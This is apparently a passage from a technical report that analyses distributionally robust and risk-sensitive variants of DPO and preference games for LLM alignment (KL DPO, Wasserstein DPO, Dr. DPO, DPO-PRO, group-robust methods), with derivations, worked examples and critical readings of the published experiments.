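The two results for the untrained model are hard to reconcile. Both papers name the same Llama model, yet its specificity is 66.4 per cent in the original benchmark and 39.7 per cent in the RSA paper. Yuan and colleagues asked the model to analyse each record before giving a verdict, and a difference in prompts may explain the gap. Measured by the mean of recall and specificity, RSA with CVaR is 13 points better than the untrained model if the RSA paper's baseline is right, but slightly worse if the original benchmark's is.

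## Distributionally robust DPO: guarding against shifted preference data

Developers train a model on comparisons made by one set of people, then deploy it to others who might have chosen differently. Annotators and users may live in different countries, tastes change, and some labels are mistakes. To allow for this, distributionally robust DPO assumes that the right dataset lies near the recorded one and minimises the loss on the worst dataset within a chosen distance. In this report's terms, it is risk-averse over training pairs. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) develops two versions, KL DPO and Wasserstein DPO.

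### The worst nearby dataset

Let $z=(x,y_1,y_2,c)$ be a comparison, where $c$ records which response won, and let $\ell_\theta(z)$ be its standard DPO loss. The observed dataset $P_n$ gives each of $n$ comparisons the weight $1/n$. The ambiguity set contains every distribution $P$ within a radius $\rho$ of $P_n$ (a number here, not the risk measure of earlier sections), and training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,D(P,P_n)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[\ell_\theta(z)\big].$$

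We can think of $P$ as chosen by an adversary who has seen the model. The distance $D$ determines which distributions the adversary can choose. KL DPO uses the KL divergence of $P$ from $P_n$, which is infinite if $P$ includes any comparison outside the dataset, so the adversary can only reweight recorded pairs.

Wasserstein DPO uses a distance that Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare to the work of reshaping one pile of sand into another. The work depends on how much sand moves and how far:

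$$W_p(P,P_n)=\Big(\min_{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\gamma$ is a plan for moving probability from $P_n$ to $P$ and $d$ is the distance between two comparisons. Under this distance the adversary can also invent comparisons that nobody collected, if they are close to recorded ones.

### KL DPO and its weights

The adversary in KL DPO chooses weights $p_i$ to maximise $\sum_i p_i\ell_i$ without exceeding the radius. With a multiplier $\tau>0$ on the limit, the problem becomes

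$$\max_p\;\sum_i p_i\ell_i-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,P_n)+\tau\rho .$$

For a fixed $\tau$ this is the RLHF problem again, with losses in place of rewards and the dataset in place of the reference policy. The same algebra gives the worst-case weights,

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}},$$

and the value $\tau\rho$ plus $\tau$ times the logarithm of the normaliser. Minimising over $\tau$ gives the dual form of the KL DPO loss:

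$$\min_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau\rho+\tau\log\mathbb E_{P_n}\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]\Big\}.$$

Suppose four pairs have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. With $\tau=1$, their exponentials are 1.11, 1.22, 1.35 and 7.39, so the last pair gets 67 per cent of the weight instead of 25 per cent. The weighted average loss rises from 0.65 to 1.40. The KL divergence of these weights from equal weights is 0.39, so $\tau=1$ corresponds to a radius of 0.39 for these losses.

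The logarithmic term is entropic risk with $\kappa=1/\tau$, applied to the losses. CVaR results from a different limit on the adversary, which caps each pair's weight at $1/\alpha$ times its original weight, so $p_i\le 1/(\alpha n)$. The adversary gives the highest-loss pair as much weight as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the weights add up to 1. The fraction $\alpha$ of pairs with the highest losses then share the weight equally, so the worst-case loss is their mean. With $\alpha=0.5$, the pairs with losses of 0.3 and 2.0 get half the weight each, and the worst-case loss is 1.15.

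If no weight grows by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$, the KL divergence is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$. A KL set of that radius therefore contains the CVaR set, and its worst-case expected loss is at least as large. This is the entropic bound on CVaR from the first section, restated for losses.

In their algorithm, Xu and colleagues fix $\tau$ instead of $\rho$. For each batch they compute the weights and minimise the weighted loss. The radius is then zero at the start of training, when every loss is $\log 2$, and grows as the losses spread out.

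### The policy that KL DPO implies

The effect of these weights on the trained policy can be worked out exactly if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, data are unlimited and the model can represent any policy. Take a pair in which a share $q$ of annotators prefer $y_1$, and let $s=\sigma(u)$ be the model's prediction of that share, where $u$ is its implied reward gap. Since $e^{\ell/\tau}$ equals $s^{-1/\tau}$ for one label and $(1-s)^{-1/\tau}$ for the other, KL DPO minimises

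$$q\,s^{-1/\tau}+(1-q)(1-s)^{-1/\tau},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{s}{1-s}=\Big(\frac{q}{1-q}\Big)^{\tau/(1+\tau)} .$$

The implied reward gap is therefore $\tau/(1+\tau)$ times the true one. A standard DPO run with $\beta$ multiplied by $(1+\tau)/\tau$ would reach the same policy. The same argument applies when the radius is fixed instead of $\tau$, because the best policy for a given radius is also the best one for the $\tau$ that solves the dual.

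In the earlier three-response example with $\beta=1$, setting $\tau=1$ doubles the effective $\beta$. The probabilities of the plain, excellent and harmful answers become 0.578, 0.420 and 0.0023. Standard DPO gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.00024, so KL DPO produces it more than nine times as often. This happens because the adversary gives more weight to dissenting labels, and the best defence is to be less certain of every preference, including the preference for harmless answers.

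Real training meets none of the three conditions in full. A model with limited capacity or training time may fit common pairs well but unusual ones poorly, and reweighting then gives more weight to the pairs the model gets wrong. KL DPO's exact optimum increases rare harm, so any reduction in practice must come from this effect.

### Wasserstein DPO as a gradient penalty

No one can search all the texts near a dataset for the worst ones. Xu and colleagues rely on a theorem from the optimisation literature which covers the Wasserstein distance of order 2. It replaces the search with a penalty on how quickly the loss changes when the data move slightly:

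$$\mathbb E_{P_n}[\ell_\theta(z)]+\rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_{P_n}\big[\|\nabla_z\ell_\theta(z)\|_2^2\big]} .$$

Text is made of discrete tokens, so the gradient is taken with respect to their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. The penalty is large if a small change to those vectors would greatly raise the loss on a preference pair.

This penalty does not match the problem that motivates the method. Xu and colleagues worry about users who prefer the other response, which changes the label but not the text, while the gradient covers only changes in the text. The theorem also assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, but a real difference between annotators and users does not shrink as the dataset grows.

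For large models they simplify further by penalising the squared gradient of each pair without the square root. They justify this as an upper bound, which holds only when the mean squared gradient is at least 1. Each update also needs two gradient computations, and because of the extra computation they report no Wasserstein DPO results for their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

### How much data the robust methods need

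Xu and colleagues prove how fast the trained parameters approach those that unlimited data would give. They assume a log-linear policy, in which the score of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features. They also assume that the responses in a pair differ enough in every feature direction, under every distribution in the ambiguity set. For Wasserstein DPO, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

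$$\|\hat\theta_n-\theta_W\|_2\;\le\;\Big(\frac{8K^2\log(2/\delta)}{\gamma^2m^2n}\Big)^{1/4}.$$

Here $m$ measures the variation between responses, and $K$ and $\gamma$ depend on $\beta$ and the permitted size of the parameters. The bound falls as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for standard DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. KL DPO has the same rate, but its bound also grows exponentially as the smallest permitted $\tau$ falls. Xu and colleagues attribute the slower rate to the difficulty of analysing a worst case and leave open whether a better proof could improve the rate.

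### Experiments with shifted preferences

In the most direct test, Xu and colleagues had GPT-2 write two continuations of each prompt, and a classifier scored them for anger and fear. They generated preference labels from a mixed reward with a weight of 0.1 on anger, so the labels mostly favoured fear, and then evaluated the models with more weight on anger. Standard DPO got much worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust methods stayed stable and scored higher.

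They next trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on prompts from HelpSteer2, a preference dataset. The labels came from ArmoRM, a reward model that rates text on 19 qualities. Each run used two of these qualities, weighted equally. Both robust methods beat standard DPO on all five evaluation scores, including three that were not used in training.

For the largest experiment, Xu and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt and paired the one ArmoRM scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They then tested general abilities with the benchmarks of the OpenLLM Leaderboard. These are some of the scores, as percentages:

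| Model and method | Following instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, standard DPO, 2 epochs | 48 | 8 | 35 | 17 |
| 1B, KL DPO, $\tau=0.05$ | 56 | 8 | 32 | 18 |
| 1B, Wasserstein DPO, $\rho=0.01$ | 52 | 9 | 34 | 19 |
| 3B, standard DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 | 30 |
| 3B, KL DPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 74 | 19 | 35 | 32 |
| 3B, Wasserstein DPO, $\rho=0.005$ | 62 | 6 | 36 | 30 |
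| 8B, standard DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 | 33 |
| 8B, KL DPO, $\tau=0.01$ | 75 | 22 | 36 | 37 |

KL DPO's gains in instruction following and mathematics are large, though the 8B model lost 8 points in multistep reasoning. The gains are hard to attribute to robustness to shifted preferences. The table has no scores for the models before training, so KL DPO may have improved the models' skills or only degraded them less than standard DPO did. All the Llama runs used $\beta=0.01$, which keeps the model only weakly tied to the reference policy. A standard DPO run with a larger $\beta$ would help separate the two explanations.

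The values of $\tau$ are also extreme. At $\tau=0.005$, a pair whose loss is 0.05 above another's gets 22,000 times the other's weight, so a few pairs could dominate each batch of 128. Xu and colleagues give no error bars, and none of their tests measures harmful output.

### Dr. DPO: less weight on high-loss pairs

If the worry is wrong labels, extra weight on high-loss pairs is the wrong response. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose Dr. DPO, which has almost the same formula as KL DPO with the signs reversed:

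$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Dr.DPO}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb E_{P_n}\big[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\big].$$

Each pair now has a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$. The table compares the methods on the four example losses. Its last column also includes the factor $\sigma(-u)$, which already gives badly ordered pairs more weight in standard DPO. This column assumes that the pairs' gradients are otherwise equal in size.

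| Method | Weights on losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0 (%) | Last pair's share of the update (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 62 |
| KL DPO, $\tau=1$ | 10, 11, 12, 67 | 90 |
| CVaR of the loss, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0, 0, 50, 50 | 77 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | 35, 31, 28, 5 | 22 |

Dr. DPO trains on the most favourable dataset nearby, because its adversary maximises the log-likelihood of the labels and so minimises the loss. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a guard against the worst case. They also state that its loss is an upper bound, up to sampling error, on the loss under any distribution within the radius. But the observed dataset is within the radius, and its average loss in the example is 0.65, which is higher than the Dr. DPO loss of 0.43.

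The method does resist random label errors, for a simpler reason. At the default $\beta'=1$, $e^{-\ell}$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. With unlimited data, Dr. DPO maximises $qs+(1-q)(1-s)$ for each pair. This is linear in $s$, so the best $s$ is 1 whenever $q$ is above one half. Randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels does not change the majority preference, so it does not change this optimum. The drawback is that the optimum is complete certainty whether 51 per cent of the labels agree or all of them do.

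Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on Anthropic HH with Pythia-2.8B after flipping a share of the training labels at random. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. The baselines included rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed rate of label errors.

| Method | Accuracy, no flips (%) | Accuracy, 40% flipped (%) | Win rate, no flips (%) | Win rate, 40% flipped (%) |
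|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO was the most accurate at every level of noise. It led even when no label flips were added, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the original labels contain errors. The win rates are harder to interpret, since Dr. DPO's rose by 5 points when 40 per cent of its labels were wrong, even though its accuracy fell.

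### DPO-PRO: shifting only the label

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that an adversary who can change whole comparisons may put weight on very unlikely prompts or responses. The model is then trained to handle cases of no practical importance and learns less from the data at hand. Their method, DPO-PRO, keeps the prompts and responses fixed and lets only the label probability shift. They argue that developers control how prompts and responses are collected, and that more data reduces the uncertainty about them but does not remove disagreement and inconsistency among annotators.

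DPO-PRO needs an estimate $q$ of the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, for example from repeated votes or a reward model. For each pair, the adversary can choose any probability $p$ with $(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q)$. The loss is linear in $p$, so the worst choice is at one end of this range:

$$\hat p=\begin{cases}\min\{1,\;q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\}&\text{if the model favours }y_2,\\[2pt]\max\{0,\;q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\}&\text{if the model favours }y_1.\end{cases}$$

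This adds only one line of arithmetic per pair, with no extra gradient and no comparison across the batch. The gradient is also exact, whereas the algorithms for KL and Wasserstein DPO approximate their robust objectives.

Kim and colleagues show that the result is the standard loss plus a penalty, namely the size of the shift times the difference between the losses under the two possible labels. That difference equals the absolute implied reward gap $|u|$, so DPO-PRO penalises confident rankings, most of all where annotators are divided. For a pair taken alone, the best prediction moves from $q$ towards one half by the size of the shift and stops there. With $\rho=0.1$:

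| Share preferring $y_1$ | Worst-case share | Reward gap, standard DPO | Reward gap, DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 4.60 | 3.14 |

If $q$ is 0 or 1, the shift is zero and DPO-PRO is identical to standard DPO. Most preference datasets record a single yes-or-no label per pair, so the method has no effect on them unless developers soften the labels, for instance by replacing 1 with 0.95.

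Kim and colleagues trained the small model Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset with 60,000 comparisons. A reward model supplied the true label probabilities, which they then mixed with the opposite labels. It also judged the trained models' answers against the preferred responses in the dataset, with these win rates:

| Method | No noise (%) | 30% flipped (%) | 60% flipped (%) |
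|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

On measures from the reward model, DPO-PRO is behind both baselines at 30 per cent noise, contrary to the claim in the paper's text that it leads at every noise level. Its lead at 60 per cent comes from an odd test. When most labels are flipped, they favour the worse response on average, so a method does better the less it learns from them. All the label probabilities then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and with $\rho=0.1$ the adversary can push each past one half. The exact optimum is then to leave the reference policy's rankings unchanged, and $\rho=0.1$ had the highest win rate in the 60 per cent column.

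With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Dr. DPO did best without noise and at 30 per cent noise, and DPO-PRO did best at 60 per cent. A second experiment used Llama 3 8B to write reward functions for a maternal health programme in which health workers can make a limited number of phone calls. Without noise, standard DPO won 55.0 per cent of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3 per cent. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, standard DPO won 45.0 per cent and DPO-PRO won 63.9 per cent. Nothing in DPO-PRO's design would make its win rate nearly double when the labels get worse, so much of the difference may be random variation between runs.

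DPO-PRO's narrow focus is a disadvantage for safety in one respect. Users who try to provoke harmful answers write prompts that annotators seldom see, and DPO-PRO treats the prompts in the dataset as reliable.

### Known groups of annotators

When developers know who made each comparison, they can limit the adversary to shifts between groups. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the loss of the worst-off group:

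$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D_g}\big[\ell_\theta(z)\big].$$

The ambiguity set consists of all mixtures of the groups' datasets $\mathcal D_g$. This protects against a user population whose mix of groups differs from the annotators', including one drawn entirely from the smallest group. During training, the algorithm raises the weight of groups with high accumulated losses and corrects for group size.

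The prompt includes the group's identity, so the model can answer each group differently. A sufficiently flexible model could then fit every group, and the same policy would be optimal for both the average and the worst group. As with KL DPO, any benefit must come from the limits of models and data. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method helps little when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and that protecting the worst group can lower average performance.

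They tested it on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions, using answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The most popular answer in a country was the preferred response, and a random alternative was the dispreferred one. They trained Gemma-2B with a squared loss from identity preference optimization, a related method, instead of the DPO loss. Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than the ordinary version. The group-robust version gave extra weight to two countries on which the model had performed poorly from the start.

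### Rare harms, hard cases and wrong labels

A high loss can come from dangerous answers, wrong labels, or two responses that are hard to tell apart. KL DPO gives all high-loss pairs more weight, and Dr. DPO gives them all less.

Wrong labels probably outnumber rare harms in most safety data. Tran and colleagues found doubtful safety labels in about 2 per cent of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs they checked. Suppose that 20 pairs in 1,000 have wrong labels, and another 2 are correctly labelled and contain a rare catastrophic answer. Suppose also that each of these 22 pairs has a loss of 2.0 and each of the rest has a loss of 0.2.

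| Method | Weight on wrong labels (%) | Weight on rare harms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 2 | 0.2 |
| KL DPO, $\tau=1$ | 11 | 1.1 |
| KL DPO, $\tau=0.25$ | 88 | 8.8 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | 0.3 | 0.03 |

KL DPO multiplies the weight of the rare harms, but it does the same to ten times as many errors, some of which may teach the model to prefer harmful answers. Dr. DPO removes most of the influence of both the errors and the harms. Adjusting $\tau$ or $\beta'$ doesn't change their relative influence, because the weights depend only on the loss.

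Xu and colleagues in effect reply that their purpose is different, since they want to handle real changes in preference, while Wu and colleagues address corrupted data. This reply is reasonable for a carefully checked dataset. With an ordinary dataset, a developer can only raise $\tau$, which brings KL DPO back towards standard DPO.

DPO-PRO handles the problem better because it uses information beyond the loss. If ten annotators agree that an answer is dangerous, $q$ is close to 1 and the label keeps nearly all its weight, however strongly the model favours the dangerous answer. If they split six to four, DPO-PRO treats the pair as uninformative. It cannot detect a mistake that all the annotators share, and it discounts harms that only a few of them recognise. Agreement also doesn't measure severity, since ten annotators may agree just as readily that an answer is rude.

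Groups provide another kind of outside information. Ramesh and colleagues note that a group can be a topic or a type of task, such as harmful requests, as well as a set of people. A developer could group all the pairs about weapons, and the group's average loss would not be scaled down for its size, even if it held only 1 per cent of the data. A few wrong labels affect a group average less than they affect a method that weights each pair by its own loss. But someone has to name the type of harm in advance and collect enough pairs to estimate its loss, so the method cannot create a group for a harm that is missing from the data. The weights also apply to recorded comparisons, not to the responses that the trained model will write, so a low worst-group loss does not directly limit how often the model produces the harm.

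## Risk-sensitive preference games: which uncertainty the risk measure covers

Giving extra weight to high-loss pairs can change a trained policy a lot or not at all, depending on what the weights apply to. Horwitz and colleagues distinguish four parts of a preference loss to which a risk measure can apply: the prompts, the response pairs sampled for training, the groups of annotators or types of harm, and the opposing response that an answer has to beat. For their own loss, the risk measure changes the best policy for a given prompt only when it applies to either of the last two.

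### Preference games and the IPO loss

DPO assumes that every response has a reward, but preferences can be circular. Annotators might prefer a detailed answer to a short one, the short one to a cautious one, and the cautious one to the detailed one. No set of rewards fits these choices. Nash learning from human feedback avoids rewards by treating alignment as a game in which two players each choose a policy. Each policy generates a response to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one. A player's payoff is the probability of winning. At equilibrium, the policy wins at least half the time on average against any opponent.

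In practice both players also pay a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy. They then end up with the same policy $\pi^*$, which satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac1\beta S(y)+C(x),\qquad S(y)=\mathbb E_{y''\sim\pi^*}\big[P(y\succ y''\mid x)\big].$$

This is the RLHF optimum with the mean win rate $S(y)$ in place of the reward. Because $S$ depends on $\pi^*$, training has to approach the solution step by step.

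The loss from identity preference optimization (IPO) turns this equation into a regression problem. Writing $s(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response, it is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb E_{(y,y')}\Big[\Big(s(y)-s(y')-\frac{S(y)-S(y')}{\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

If $y$ beats the opponent 70 per cent of the time, $y'$ beats it 40 per cent of the time and $\beta=0.1$, the two log-ratios should differ by 3. In self-play, the opponent is the current version of the model.

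Horwitz and colleagues replace the mean win rate with a risk measure over the opponent's response:

$$S_\rho(y)=\rho_{\,y''\sim\pi^*}\big(P(y\succ y''\mid x)\big).$$

With CVaR at $\alpha=0.25$, a response's score is its average win probability against the quarter of opposing responses it does worst against. The equilibrium satisfies the same equation as before, with $S_\rho$ in place of $S$.

Under risk aversion, the two players' payoffs no longer add up to 1. One model can still train against itself if the risk measure goes up by $c$ whenever $c$ is added to the payoff, as CVaR and entropic risk do. Both players then face the same equation up to a constant, which disappears when the probabilities are normalised. Other forms of caution can lack this property. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) reports that adding pessimism to a preference game breaks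 its symmetry.

The equilibrium is a version of the one in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2025), which combines risk aversion with bounded rationality. Boundedly rational players favour better options but don't always choose the best one, and here the KL penalty produces that behaviour. Horwitz and colleagues' proof of fast convergence requires the distortion from the risk measure to be small relative to $\beta$. They expect training to cycle when the distortion is larger.

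### Four places for a risk measure

| Source of uncertainty | Average that the risk measure replaces | Best policy for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Loss over prompts | Unchanged |
| Sampled response pairs | Loss over pairs | Unchanged |
| Annotators or harm groups | Preference probability over groups | Changes |
| Opponent's response | Win probability over opponents | Changes |

The top two rows follow from the form of the IPO loss. Its target is a difference between two scores, so a sufficiently flexible model can match the target for every pair at once, even when preferences are cyclic. Every squared error is then zero, so reweighting the errors has no effect. Applying the risk measure over groups or opponents changes the scores, and therefore the target.

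The top two rows are what this report calls risk over training pairs. None of the four rows is risk over outputs, because the risk measure never covers the trained policy's own response. The equilibrium policy maximises the ordinary mean of $S_\rho(y)$ over its own responses, minus the KL penalty, so a rare bad response counts only in proportion to its probability. This is easy to miss in self-play because the opponent's responses come from the same model. But opponent risk is about strong opposing answers that might beat the model's answer, while risk over outputs is about the model's own worst answers.

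### How far the distinction carries to standard DPO

When annotators disagree about a pair, the average standard DPO loss on that pair stays positive even at its minimum. If a share $q$ of them prefer $y_1$, the minimum is where the model predicts $q$, and multiplying the average loss by a positive weight does not move it. So if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the language model is flexible enough, reweighting whole pairs or prompts leaves the DPO optimum unchanged.

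KL DPO differs because it reweights individual labelled comparisons, which moves the best prediction towards one half. Kim and colleagues' DPO-PRO also moves the prediction, by shifting the label probability, so it belongs with risk over annotators.

The following example shows when reweighting affects harm. Suppose 90 per cent of prompts are ordinary and 10 per cent are dangerous, and the model can either answer fully or refuse. On ordinary prompts, 80 per cent of annotators prefer the full answer. On dangerous prompts, 95 per cent prefer the refusal. The reference policy gives each response half the time, and $\beta=1$.

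A model that can treat the two kinds of prompt separately learns to answer 5 per cent of dangerous prompts, the same rate as in the labels. Giving the dangerous prompts 5 or 100 times as much weight does not change this rate.

Now suppose that the model has only one adjustable tendency to refuse, which it applies to all prompts. The best setting matches the average share of annotators who prefer refusal, which is $0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.95=0.275$. The model then answers 72.5 per cent of dangerous requests. The average loss is 1.24 on dangerous prompts and 0.52 on ordinary ones, so a method that emphasises high losses gives the dangerous prompts more weight:

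| Model and training | Dangerous requests answered (%) | Ordinary requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate settings, any positive weights | 5 | 20 |
| One setting, equal weights | 72.5 | 27.5 |
| One setting, CVaR of the loss, $\alpha=0.5$ | 65 | 35 |
| One setting, CVaR of the loss, $\alpha=0.25$ | 50 | 50 |

Here, reweighting lowers the rate of harm but increases refusals of ordinary requests. Reducing $\alpha$ below 0.25 has no further effect, because the two kinds of prompt then have equal losses. At that point the model also behaves exactly like the reference policy.

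Real language models fall between these cases because they can tell many prompts apart but share parameters between them and train for a limited time. Some prompts also contribute little to training, which *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes to their possible responses being too similar, such as small variations on "yes". Weights can influence which prompts a model learns in the time available, even if they would not affect the final optimum.

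CVaR can also remove the incentive to learn from safety data. In the flexible model, ordinary prompts have a higher loss than dangerous ones (0.50 against 0.20) because annotators disagree about them more. At $\alpha=0.5$, the worst half of the prompts are all ordinary, so dangerous prompts get no weight. The model could answer up to 38 per cent of dangerous requests without raising the CVaR of the loss. The IPO loss avoids this problem because every error is zero at its optimum.

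### The DPO variant and opponent risk

An appendix to the paper adds risk measures to several preference losses and uses entropic risk for DPO's. The DPO variant freezes the opponent at the reference policy and scores each response by

$$R_\tau(y)=-\frac1\tau\log\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{-\tau P(y\succ y'\mid x)}\big],$$

where a larger $\tau$ means more caution. It then uses these scores in the squared IPO loss. A developer could calculate the scores before training, since the opponent never changes. But doing so requires several extra responses to each prompt and a judge that can estimate win probabilities, neither of which an ordinary set of preference pairs includes.

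Horwitz and colleagues state that as $\tau$ goes to zero, the variant recovers standard DPO apart from the squared error. Their reason is that the mean win rate against the reference policy is equivalent to the reward. But DPO defines two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt, and the win rate and the reward differ by more than that. In the earlier example of a plain, an excellent and a harmful answer with rewards of 1, 2 and −3, the mean win rates are 0.44, 0.67 and 0.02. The plain and harmful answers are four times as far apart in reward as the excellent and plain ones, but less than twice as far apart in win rate.

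Using win probabilities as scores also limits how strongly the method can suppress a response. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so the log-ratios of two responses can differ by at most $1/\beta$, even if one response is catastrophic.

More caution can even make a harmful answer more common. The table gives the exact optimum for the same three answers at $\beta=0.1$, with the opponent frozen at the reference policy:

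| Score | Plain | Excellent | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 0.190 | 0.810 | 0.00009 |
| Entropic risk, $\tau=10$ | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.00016 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.25$ | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.00039 |

The harmful answer loses to nearly every opponent, so its score is close to zero under any of these measures. Risk aversion lowers the scores of the two good answers, which do better against some opponents than others. This narrows the gap between good and harmful answers, so the harmful answer becomes up to 4.5 times as frequent. In self-play, CVaR also raises the harmful answer's probability, from 0.00026 to 0.00039. Opponent risk is better suited to a response that beats most alternatives but loses badly to a few.

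### Risk over annotators

Applying the risk measure across annotators can reduce a harm that most of them miss. Suppose one of two equally likely responses contains a subtle danger. Ninety per cent of annotators don't notice it and prefer the dangerous response 60 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent are experts, who prefer it only 2 per cent of the time. If training uses average preferences, with the reference policy as the opponent and $\beta=0.1$, the trained model gives the dangerous response 60 per cent of the time. Scoring each response by the 10 per cent of annotators least favourable to it reduces this to 13 per cent.

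The method requires information about which annotators are experts. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects feedback but is missing from the training data. If the experts' identities are hidden, the dataset shows only that 54 per cent of annotators prefer the dangerous response.

If the prompt includes the group's identity, as in Ramesh and colleagues' method, risk over annotators becomes risk over prompts and does not change a flexible model's optimum, so non-experts in the example would still receive the dangerous response.

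### Experiments with opponent risk

Horwitz and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and trained it on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared risk-averse self-play with risk-neutral versions of the same algorithms. One of these algorithms, the extragradient method, takes a trial step and uses the preferences found there for the real update. All preference training was online, rather than offline as in DPO. A judge model scored responses during training, and opponents came from the current policy. The experiments did not include standard DPO as a baseline or test the DPO variant.

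The tests used four sets of held-out prompts: 100 chosen at random, 100 where the preferred response was not the safer one (the conflict set), 100 with the most severe harms (severity 3), and 136 with mild harms. Each model wrote four responses per prompt, which were compared with responses from eight opponents. Five opponents were the starting model at different sampling temperatures, one of which produced near-gibberish. The other three were two Qwen models and SmolLM2. A response won only if the judge preferred it and a separate cost model rated it safer than the opponent's.

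The main measure was CVaR at 0.25, the mean win rate on the worst quarter of prompts. These are the changes in percentage points from a risk-neutral IPO model that used one opponent sample per update:

| Test prompts | IPO, entropic, $\tau=5$ | IPO, entropic, $\tau=10$ | Extragradient, entropic, $\tau=5$ | IPO, CVaR, $\alpha=0.25$ | IPO, CVaR, $\alpha=0.125$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +2.1 | +6.6 | +6.3 | +6.3 | +2.2 |
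| Conflict | +3.4 | +6.4 | −1.5 | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| Severity 3 | −1.0 | +3.7 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Low severity | −1.7 | +3.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Average | +0.7 | +5.0 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.3 |

Only entropic risk at $\tau=10$ beat the baseline on all four sets. Every other setting did worse than the baseline on at least one. These results are weaker than the paper's claim that risk-averse methods are consistently better.

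The paper reports no uncertainty for these gains, but it does for the worst eighth of prompts. On the random set, the score on these prompts rose from 27.1 ± 12.3 to 37.1 ± 9.5 with entropic risk at $\tau=10$. On severity 3, it rose from 57.2 ± 5.7 to 60.9 ± 4.8. The ranges overlap in both cases. Comparing the models prompt by prompt might give a clearer answer, since they were all tested on the same prompts, but an eighth of 100 prompts is only about a dozen.

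The number of opponent samples may explain part of the gain. Estimating a tail takes several samples, and the appendix describes risk-averse training with eight opponent samples per update. When the risk-neutral models also used eight, the distributions of win rates were largely indistinguishable on the random set. They differed on the conflict set, most clearly on severity 3. Against the eight-sample IPO baseline, entropic risk raised the safety win rate on the random set by 1 to 3 points without lowering the preference win rate.

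Horwitz and colleagues also tested what they call group robustness, using the dataset's four severity levels. According to the appendix, the basic version used no risk measure and gave the levels fixed weights in the ratio 1:2:4:8. A second version applied CVaR across the levels. Both versions changed how much the model trained on each kind of prompt, so they tested risk over prompts rather than annotators. Both did slightly worse than opponent risk in the head-to-head comparisons.

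Like the Ra-DPO and RSA experiments, these tests measure rare harm poorly. A win requires an answer to be safer than the opponent's, but the answer can still be unsafe, and narrowly losing the safety comparison counts the same as writing something catastrophic. The tail is also taken over prompts, after each prompt's result is averaged over several responses and opponents. A model that wrote one disastrous answer in a thousand would probably score almost the same as one that wrote none.

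### Alignment via optimal transport

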